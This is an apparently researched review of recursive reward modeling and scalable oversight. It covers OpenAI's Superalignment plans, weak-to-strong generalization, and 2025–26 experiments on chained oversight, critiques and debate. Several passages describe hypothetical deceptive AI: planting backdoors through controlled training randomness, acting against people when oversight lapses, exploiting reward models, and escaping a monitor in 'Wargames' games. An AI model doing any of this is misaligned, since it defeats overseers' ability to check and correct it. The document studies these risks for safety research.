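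Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly built the researcher within three. He put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. On a play-money prediction market, the chance of the harder goal, succeeding within four years, was 15%.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

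OpenAI's plans relied heavily on the 2018 proposal's assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. Leike defended this assumption at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He argued that if it holds, a person with an assistant has an advantage over a similarly smart AI that produces the work, and people can keep supervising increasingly hard tasks.

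Besides the mathematical problems in the 2018 paper, Leike gave everyday examples of work that is easier to judge than to do. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers spend much less time assessing work than their employees spend doing it. He also noted exceptions, such as that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and that encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing one in encrypted data. A more worrying exception is nutritional supplements, because buyers cannot check what is in them without a laboratory, and low-quality products flood the market. A reward model trained by people who cannot judge the work would similarly lead an agent to produce low-quality work.

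His most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Even so, two committees that judged the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them, because both would reject most papers. At 77% agreement, they disagree on 23% of papers. Each committee therefore accepts 11.5% of all papers against the other's decision, which is 46% of the papers it accepts. Reviewers do pick up a real signal in a few hours, but it is weak for many of the accepted papers. Two committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw.

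Leike acknowledged that none of this proves that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. He added that if it were not, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. That would be a bad outcome, but this is not a reason to think that evaluation is easier.

In online comments around the same time, Leike distinguished two versions of the claim. The strong version is that people can recognize good alignment proposals on their own, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this unlikely, but if it were true, ordinary reward modeling would probably be enough. The weaker version, which is all that recursive reward modeling needs, is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

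He also pointed out that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, since the system can always write more. This sets a high standard for evaluation when good proposals are rare, and evaluation can fall short of it even if it is far easier than generation. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals are sound, and that reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. They would be right about 90% of the time, but they would accept four sound proposals and nine or ten unsound ones.

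Leike still had doubts about philosophy, where he could imagine an AI writing a manifesto that was persuasive and very hard to refute.

### Work designed to pass review

Sports teams and phone makers mostly do not try to hide defects from the judge in the way a deceptive AI might. Leike called this an important caveat and noted that even Go programs that beat the best human players have simple weaknesses an opponent can exploit. In his example, a malicious AI writes code for training another model and secretly controls the random numbers the training uses. Controlling those numbers is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the attacker can trigger later. A reviewer who does not know the trick would find nothing wrong with the code.

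Leike's answer was to give the reviewer an equally capable assistant. He told the AXRP podcast that a model that can plant a flaw should also have learned that such flaws are possible, so a second copy trained to report problems should be able to warn people. This works only if the assistant reports what it detects. In December 2022, Leike wrote that Saunders and colleagues had measured a surprisingly small gap between detecting flaws and describing them in critiques. His team had since struggled to produce a clear example of the problem, even with code written for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

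However, an assistant that knows about a trick may still not find where it was used. Contractors later planted bugs to train CriticGPT because planting a bug is easier than finding one, and a deceptive agent would have the same advantage. Leike also noted that people who suspect code contains a trap cannot safely run it to see what happens, and that rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. He left open how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world.

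Leike had a firmer answer for a model that relies on an intuition it cannot explain. Suppose a program works only if a certain large number is prime, and the model "just knows" that it is. The assistant can point out that there is no evidence, and people can throw the program away. They will lose some correct work. This loss is part of the alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up for safety. Leike thought the tax mattered less for an automated researcher, which does not have to compete with other products.

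He conceded that this has limits. An AI might design drugs by predicting their effects in detail without being able to explain its predictions. Even with help, people could not tell whether a drug was safe without human trials, which might miss slow-developing side effects, so recursive reward modeling would not work well there. The reply is also less convincing for Barnes and Christiano's footbridge, where the agent does offer plenty of evidence.

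### Plans, results and the equally capable assistant

Christiano thought most of Leike's high-level points were correct, but he preferred judging proposed actions to judging results. He added that if a system performed much worse when people judged only its proposals, that would be a warning sign, because it would mean the model understood things about the world that people did not.

In 2023 he was not yet very worried about this cost, or about agents seizing control of whatever measures their results. He thought that judging proposals was about as effective as judging results in most areas, and that people might get a lot of research out of AI before a takeover became a real risk. He expected developers to mix the two and adjust the balance as evidence came in. They would need good tests of whether a model could seize control and whether it might try, and he hoped OpenAI would build them.

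Christiano was unsure where Leike stood on this, but Leike's AXRP interview suggests that their views were closer than the thread implies. Leike said that people training an automated researcher could rate its ideas without waiting for a project to finish, by judging whether a proposed direction looked better than their own. This is much like judging a proposal, and it avoids rewarding an agent for seizing control of the outcome, but raters are more likely to reward ideas that only look good.

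Christiano and Leike also agreed that the safety of recursive reward modeling depends on the balance of offense and defense between an agent and the people and assistants who check it. Christiano observed that Leike's case for the method, unlike his own argument for amplification, does not assume that a huge tree of people consulting one another would give good answers. If the agent usually wins, adding more levels will not help, because the new agent will have learned to get past its judges. The balance can be tested, but in both of OpenAI's critique projects people planted the flaws, and no model was trying to deceive anyone.

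### Weak models that train strong ones

In December 2022 Leike wanted to avoid depending on generalization. He wrote that people who stop evaluating their systems and trust them to generalize are "flying blind", because they cannot tell when the generalization fails. He wanted people to check a random sample of everything the systems did, with recursive help where necessary. By July 2023, Collin Burns was leading a group at OpenAI that studied generalization, and Leike told AXRP that he was reconsidering. He thought relying on generalization might be reasonable if researchers understood it well enough to say something meaningful about it.

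The Superalignment team's first paper came from this group. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn a task properly from a supervisor that often gets it wrong. People will be in that supervisor's position if AI becomes much smarter than they are. Since no such AI existed, the researchers had a small model stand in for the people:

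1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. These labels contained mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling.

The large model has probably picked up most of what it needs from its original training. The hope is that the labels show it which task to do, and that it then does the task better than the supervisor. It could also simply learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. To measure what happened, the researchers calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

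$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in training as the smallest. The tasks were 22 standard language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred. The conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), gives these results:

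| Task | PGR with the supervisor's labels alone | Effect of a chain of intermediate models | Best result from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Small improvement | From about 25% to nearly 80%, for the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Clear improvement, especially for larger students | |
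| Preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, almost never over 20% | No improvement | A gain of about 10–20% from extra training on unrated conversations |

The near-80% result came from changing the training to reward the student for keeping its own confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, reports that a GPT-4 model trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The change slightly hurt smaller students and did not work on the ChatGPT preferences.

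The preference task matters most for recursive reward modeling because it is itself reward modeling. If a weak supervisor picks the preferred answer 62% of the time and the ceiling is 72%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap (a PGR of 10%) reaches only 63%. In 2023 Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, though the conference version says only that it "may". They measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not use RL to train an agent against them, so the experiment does not show whether an agent could exploit the student's errors.

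### A chain without people

The chain of intermediate models is the part that most resembles recursion. A small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which then labels examples for one larger still. In chess, the researchers put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the largest student. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the student, whereas students trained directly on the weakest labels had gained little beyond a certain point. Burns and colleagues suspect that the chain helped less on the other tasks because a larger gap between supervisor and student had not hurt results there.

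These results show that the outcome of passing supervision along a series of models depends on the task. But the procedure differs from the 2018 proposal, because each model replaced the previous judge and none helped a person judge. On the preference task, the series did no better than having the first model supervise the last directly, which does not show whether errors grew along the series.

The setup also differs from the real problem in ways that could make the results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make it easier for them to copy their supervisors' mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating small ones. They had also probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, while no text contains superhuman answers. To check this second worry, the researchers used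 an old image classifier to supervise newer vision models trained on unlabeled images. The newer models recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so strong results are possible without that head start, at least for images.

### Combining the two approaches

Scalable oversight tries to improve people's judgment, whereas weak-to-strong generalization tries to get more out of judgment that remains poor. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike (2023) expected to need both and listed ways to combine them. With recursive reward modeling, people would compare outputs with AI help, and the most powerful model available would be trained on those comparisons as a reward model, using the best weak-to-strong technique. Agents would then train against that reward model. He also suggested using recursive reward modeling as a check, in which people would train an agent on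 a weak-to-strong reward model and then use that agent to help look for problems in its own behavior.

Leike pointed out that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained this way holds up when an agent optimizes against it. Frozen reward models had failed under the same pressure in 2018, which limited the Atari results.

Leike also disliked what he called a "leap of faith on generalization". When people apply the technique to a task that nobody can check, they have to trust that it works as it did elsewhere. A superhuman model could probably tell when people were doing this, and that would be a natural time for it to act against them. Leike preferred to use generalization to check a system trained by other means, or to reduce the amount of assisted feedback needed. More generally, he wanted many independent checks on the consistency of a model's statements, so that a deceptive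 model could pass them all only if it were extremely capable.

Leike guessed in the post that an automated alignment researcher might correspond to a model with up to 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level one, and that covering this gap might take two or three steps of recursive reward modeling. He expected weak-to-strong generalization to cover a factor of about 10, and the advantage of evaluation over generation to cover at least another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

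There is little evidence for this. In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the difference between the quality of answers that raters could write and the quality they could judge was equivalent to a roughly 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute. If every step gained that much, two steps would be enough to reach a factor of 10,000, but if each gained only a factor of 10, it would take four. The InstructGPT figure comes from people judging answers to ordinary requests, and nobody had measured how much a single assisted step gains or whether later steps gain as much. Leike himself called the 10,000 a "rough educated guess".

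### The end of the Superalignment team

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, an article for *Fortune*, that Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned within days. The company then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other jobs.

Leike explained his decision in public posts. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months. He said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which made the research harder and harder.

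Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its computing through the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Most of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

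According to one of these people, OpenAI also never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If it meant the last of these, a small share in the first ten months would not have broken the promise, but that reading would not explain why managers refused requests far below the total. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not comment for the article. Leike confirmed the shortage in his posts but gave no figures.

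The shortage undermined the team's main bet, which Leike had described to AXRP as turning computing power into alignment, for example by running more critiques or, eventually, more copies of an automated researcher. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas but did not say what they were, so it is unclear whether a recursive experiment was one of them.

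Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and answered that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical approaches to future ones. Under Leike's schedule, the team had more than a year left to find out which oversight techniques worked.

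## Experiments on repeated oversight, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's published experiments had never used an agent trained on assisted feedback to help people evaluate another agent. In 2025 and 2026, researchers elsewhere worked on parts of this step. One group measured how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one and calculated how well a chain of such pairs would work. Others studied critiques of critiques, or tested whether a weak judge's verdicts were good enough to serve as a reward. One study trained a model and used it to train the next, without involving people.

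### One step of oversight

A chain of overseers depends on every step, so Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, began by measuring single steps. They treated oversight as a game between two language models. The Guard tries to detect or contain the Houdini, which tries to get past it and is usually the more capable of the two. Up to 14 models played both parts in four games:

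- In Mafia, a party game, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates a villager each night. By day, the players discuss and vote on whom to throw out. The five villagers are the Guards.
- In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and the Guard decides which is right. If the question is about a text, the Guard does not see the text.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it passes its original tests but fails on an input the Houdini has chosen. The Guard then reads the code and has to say whether something is hidden in it.
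- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitoring system. A third model narrates what happens over five simulated months and decides whether the AI got out.

Engels and colleagues turned the results into ratings like those in chess, with one rating for each model as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, then

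$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard wins half of its games when the ratings are equal, 36% when it is 100 points behind, 24% at 200 points behind and 9% at 400.

A more capable model is not necessarily much better at a particular game, so the researchers compared each model's game rating with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They call the Arena rating an imperfect measure of general ability. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once it played perfectly. Ratings in a simple counting game, for which the models wrote competing programs, roughly followed this pattern.

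In the oversight games, general ability helped one side more than the other. In Mafia, the villagers gained more from it than the Mafia player did. In Debate, more capable judges performed better, but more capable debaters did not. Much the same was true of monitors and escaping AIs in Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gained a lot and the Guard hardly anything.

The Backdoor Code result is less bad for oversight than it looks. More capable Houdinis were better at producing working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard. The game counts a failed backdoor as a loss for the Houdini, so the Houdini's rating reflects both programming skill and concealment. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks and would often have been obvious to people.

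### A chain of overseers on paper

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which in turn becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. They call this nested scalable oversight and list recursive reward modeling among the methods with the same goal. The chain works only if the Guard wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the Guard's chances of winning each step.

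In the simplest case, each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating both as a Guard and as a Houdini. Let $D$ be the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, $n$ the number of equal steps, and $L$ the Guard's lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. With its terms regrouped, the formula is

$$P(\text{chain succeeds}) = \left(1+10^{(D/n-L)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

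In one of the paper's examples, the final Houdini is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. A Houdini only as capable as the Guard would score 500 points lower in the game, which would put it 200 points behind the Guard, so $L$ is 200.

If the first Guard faces the final Houdini directly, it is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With two steps, it first faces a Houdini halfway up the scale, which is 250 points more capable but only 50 points better at the game, and the Guard wins 43% of the time. If it wins, the halfway model becomes the Guard and has the same 43% chance against the final Houdini. Both steps succeed 18% of the time, slightly more than the 15% for a single step.

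A third step lowers the overall chance of success to 16%, since all three Guards must win and each is only a slight favorite at 55%. Making the steps smaller can't solve this, because a Guard with a 200-point lead beats even an equally capable Houdini only 76% of the time. The table shows other leads over the same 500-point distance.

| Steps | Each step succeeds, lead of 200 | Chain succeeds, lead of 200 | Chain succeeds, no lead | Chain succeeds, lead of 500 |
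|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15.1% | 5.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43% | 18.4% | 3.7% | 65.3% |
| 3 | 55% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 64% | 10.7% | 0.6% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 3.0% | 0.02% | 48.5% |

If overseeing is no easier than evading oversight for models of equal ability, every extra step in a chain makes oversight less effective, and Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is then best. Leike and Christiano had already agreed that the safety of recursive reward modeling depends on this balance. Engels and colleagues also calculated that a modest advantage for the overseer supports only a short chain.

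The researchers also applied the calculation to the ratings from their own games. If the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, even the best number of steps gives the chain a success rate of only 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates fall as the gap grows. The Debate figure looks high only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four figures are extrapolations, since the models' Chatbot Arena ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377 and no two were 400 points apart.

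Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, trained no models, and calculated the result for the chain. Their formula treats a Houdini that loses as the next trusted Guard, but catching a model in a game does not make it trustworthy. Recursive reward modeling would have to make the model trustworthy through training. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. The researchers acknowledge that real steps may affect one another, making errors compound or shrink, so the calculation does not show how much of one step's error carries over to the next.

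### Critiques of critiques

The 2018 proposal described a chain of three agents in which one agent helps a reader judge another agent's help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They suggested that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging the judgment is easier still. For example, someone who could not check a long proof might still be able to check a critique that points to a particular line.

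Their procedure uses multiple-choice questions with known answers:

1. Two people, or two runs of a model, answer a question and explain their reasoning.
2. Two critics each read the question and both answers, write an assessment, and choose an answer of their own.
3. Two second-level critics do the same after reading the answers and both critiques.
4. A third-level critic reads everything written so far and gives a final answer.

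Deeper levels of critique build on more work, so some improvement is likely in any case. Wen and colleagues estimated that a second-level critique takes about as much total effort as five separate answers, and a third-level critique as much as seven. They therefore compared the critiques with majority votes that took the same effort.

In the first experiment, 32 college graduates answered questions from Chinese exams and criticized one another's work. In the second, the same people judged answers and critiques written by two Qwen2.5 models (7B and 72B), on harder questions that the models answered better than the graduates did. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from people at each level.

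| Who wrote the material, and the task | No critique | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, college English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People, high school math | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People, high school Chinese | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | |
| People, figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | |
| People, civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | |
| Small model, harder math | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
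| Large model, harder math | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Small model, advanced English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Large model, advanced English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people judged other people's work, accuracy rose at every level, and they usually needed less time at the deeper levels. But a vote could achieve much of the same gain. On the civil service exam, a vote among five people who had answered alone was 83.6% accurate, compared with 85.9% for a second-level critique. The critique had a larger advantage in high school math, at 90.6% against 81.8%. Math accuracy rose further to 93.8% at the third level, but each test had only 64 questions, so that rise amounts to two questions.

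The advantage became less reliable when people judged the models. Accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four cases. At the second level, people beat the AI critiques they were reading by 5.5 to 8.6 percentage points in three cases and did slightly worse in the fourth. At the third level, they beat the critiques by 1.6 to 3.9 points in three cases and did worse by 0.8 points in the other. These differences again amount to a few questions, so the experiment does not establish whether the benefit ends at the third level or continues.

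The researchers also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This gave the critics some disagreement to examine, but it removed the most dangerous cases for oversight. If a model always makes the same mistake, both of its answers will contain it, and its critiques probably will too.

Models did worse than people when they had to judge on their own. In most settings, their critiques at every level struggled to beat their original answers. Wen and colleagues looked at what two of the models did when the pair of answers or critiques in front of them agreed or disagreed:

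| Judging model | Level | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Critique | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Third level | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Critique | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Third level | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

The numbers are the share of cases in which the judging model chose the right answer. By the third level, both models nearly always accepted an answer that their two inputs agreed on, right or wrong, so they caught almost none of the shared errors. This is direct evidence about how errors pass between levels of evaluation, although no training took place between the levels. Training might teach a critic to question agreement or reward it for agreeing.

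### A weak judge's verdicts as reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how accurate a training reward would be if it came from a weaker model's judgments of a stronger one. The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, because a program can check the solutions to both.

A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. The same model also plays a critic, which agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives its reasons. Each role has two turns to speak. A weaker model then reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and marks the solution correct or incorrect. In RL, the solution would earn a reward only if marked correct. The main comparison is with consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic.

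Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge that approves everything can still have high accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because its F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

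| Task | Strong model (share of problems it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
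| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic helped mainly by reducing how often the judge approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Wrong approvals are the more useful error to reduce, because an agent rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it but learns nothing from a missed reward for a correct one.

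The pairs that improved differed from the others in two ways. The critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed the transcripts, they found signs that the gpt-oss-20B judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. They present the link between these two conditions and improvement as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairs and the logic puzzles were much harder than the code problems.

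When the critic helped, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so the critic's verdicts would have made about equally good labels without the judge. A separate judge matters most when a critic might mislead it, but every critic in this experiment could take whichever side it thought right. The experiment shows that a judge can adopt a better critic's assessment, but not that it could resist a dishonest critic.

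Later speeches added no measurable benefit. The judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the opening statements, so a single critique was enough. This result is more favorable to critiques than the results of OpenAI's two critique projects, in which a model's critiques did not measurably improve people's choices between two answers. However, the tasks and judges were different.

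Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on these labels. They warn that a model trained on better labels may not improve or stay robust. An agent in training would search for wrong solutions that both the critic and the judge approve, as agents in Atari did when they exploited frozen reward models. Scoring a fixed set of solutions can't show how many of those wrong solutions an agent would find.

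### Training that repeats

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a chain of models. As in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, they trained a larger model on a smaller model's labels, but they tried to keep only the correct labels. Using questions with known answers, they trained a small neural network to estimate from the labeling model's internal activations how likely its answer was to be right. They then applied this network to new questions and trained the larger model on the answers with the highest estimates.

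The larger model could then become the teacher of a still larger student, and the process could repeat. In a chain of Qwen3 models that started with 0.6 billion parameters and ended with 14 billion, the gains grew from one generation to the next. The chain also did better than having the smallest model teach the large ones directly. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, a chain of intermediate models clearly helped on chess puzzles but not on reward modeling.

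A single step could be enough to match training on correct answers. The smallest Qwen3 model got 52.6% of a set of general-knowledge questions right. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% before training, 87.1% after training on the small model's filtered answers, and 87.0% after training on the correct answers. The filter added little here, since training on a random selection of the small model's answers still raised the large model's score to 86.0%. It made much more difference with the OLMo2 models, where the largest student scored 74.7% with a random selection, 80.9% with the filter and 81.2% with correct answers.

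The filter worked on new question sets of the same form as those it had learned from, but got worse when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it to another kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A task that nobody can check has no known answers, so researchers would have to train the filter on something else and trust it to transfer. In 2023, Leike disliked relying on this kind of transfer. The teachers also supply answers rather than helping anyone evaluate, so the chain shows repeated training without the assistance that recursive reward modeling depends on.

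In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticizes a strong model's answers over repeated rounds of training. The strong model revises each answer using the critique, then learns to answer without the critique as it would with it. The same weak model remains the critic throughout, and it comments on new answers in each round because the strong model's mistakes change as it learns.

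Before any training, critiques from a model of 3.8 billion parameters improved a 14-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. When Jin and colleagues chose the worst critiques and gave the larger model 16 attempts at each science question, it was right at least once 83.3% of the time, compared with 83.8% without critiques. Because bad critiques could remove the benefit, they kept only those that seemed relevant and led to a correct revision for training. They report that the larger model improved over successive rounds.

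Jin and colleagues designed the method for supervisors who cannot judge the final answer, but someone must know the correct answer to filter the critiques. No one could apply this filter on a task beyond human judgment. The critic also stays the same while the model it criticizes improves, so the experiment does not test whether a newly trained model makes a better assistant for the next one.

Of the published studies discussed here, these come closest to the missing step, though a company may have tried the whole procedure without publishing the attempt.

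### Models in place of human judges

A direct test of recursive reward modeling has to meet four conditions, and each of these studies leaves out most of them.

| Study | Reward modeling trains an assistant to help people evaluate | People's assisted judgments train a reward model | RL agent compared with one trained on unassisted feedback, using known answers | Step repeated on a harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
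| Engels and colleagues | No | No: models are the judges | No training | Calculated only |
| Wen and colleagues | No: existing models write the critiques | People judge, but train no reward model | No training | Three levels of critique, but on the same question |
| Elasky and colleagues | No: existing models act as critics | No: a model judges, and its verdicts train nothing | No training, though known answers check the verdicts | No |
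| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | No: the teacher supplies answers | No | In part: known answers and several comparison students, but no assisted evaluation | In part: each student teaches the next, larger one |
| Jin and colleagues | No: an existing model writes the critiques | No | No: another training method replaces RL, and known answers select the critiques | In part: repeated rounds with the same critic |

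Only Wen and colleagues' study used human evaluators. In the others, a weaker model replaced the person or a procedure made the person unnecessary. Using models instead of people let Engels and colleagues play every Guard against every Houdini many times, which would have been very expensive with people. It also lets researchers choose how far the judge lags behind the model it judges. A positive result with a weak model as judge shows that help can improve a judge's labels on problems it often cannot solve, but not that people would use the same help as well.

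The judge's habits can determine the result. Elasky and colleagues gave their judges the same type of help, but some checked it while others stopped checking once a critic was present. Experiments with models cannot settle which group a tired contractor would resemble. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT removed some of its false complaints, which suggests that people don't simply accept what a critic says. Wen and colleagues' participants also gained more from critiques than most of the models did, although the two groups worked on different questions. Replacing people with models could therefore make assisted oversight look either better or worse than it is.

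Weak and strong models from the same developer may also share training data and make the same mistakes. A judge that misses the same errors as the agent will approve them, and a second copy of the agent acting as critic may not point them out. People also miss errors, but not always the same ones. Experiments with model judges may therefore underestimate how well human judges would catch errors that any attentive person would notice, and overestimate how well they would resist arguments that appeal to people in particular.

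Replacing the human overseer with a weak model also removes part of the original problem. A weak model can stand in for a person who is bad at checking code, but it has no intentions for the agent to learn. In these experiments, test suites, answer keys and game rules determined what counted as correct, whereas Leike and colleagues proposed reward modeling for tasks where only the user's intentions determine it.

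## How laboratories evaluate their models now, and what the name has come to mean

Even in ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores far more answers than people review. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey that ranks training methods by how little they depend on people, therefore places RLHF on two levels, one where people judge individual answers and the next where a reusable evaluator applies their standards to many more.

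Recursive reward modeling has both parts and also trains an assistant to help the people who make the judgments. If a language model makes those judgments, the reward model learns that model's opinions instead of a person's. Laboratories now use both kinds of judgment. Elasky and colleagues write that training pipelines often use either human or AI feedback, and that both can be unstable because human labels are expensive and machine labels can be easy to exploit.

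### Debate in place of recursion at Google DeepMind

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind, as the laboratory is now called, intends to supervise very capable systems. They call AI help with human judgment "amplified oversight". Their standard is that a person's feedback on a single output should be as good as if that person understood every reason the AI had for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect.

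One example is an AI that writes legal contracts thousands of pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one. A second AI, trained to find flaws, can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly decide whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract. This is the plan-and-objection version of the 2018 proposal.

A person may also be unable to tell whether the criticism is right. Recursive reward modeling would deal with this by training another assistant to help judge the critic. DeepMind proposed the method, but the plan Shah and colleagues wrote there gives it only a few sentences. They planned to focus most heavily on debate instead, because of its theoretical properties and because language models make it possible to test.

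The experiments they review don't clearly favor debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not significantly outperform directly asking a weak model when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Rein (2024) had models debate code in front of people with no programming experience and applied RLHF. The findings were mostly negative. OpenAI's preliminary tests had run into the same difficulty with people who could not program.

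### Help for people who check facts

Google DeepMind has also tested ways to help human raters judge whether sentences written by its Gemini chatbot are true, a task the company needs done. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers to real users. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

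The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on the sentence's accuracy. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

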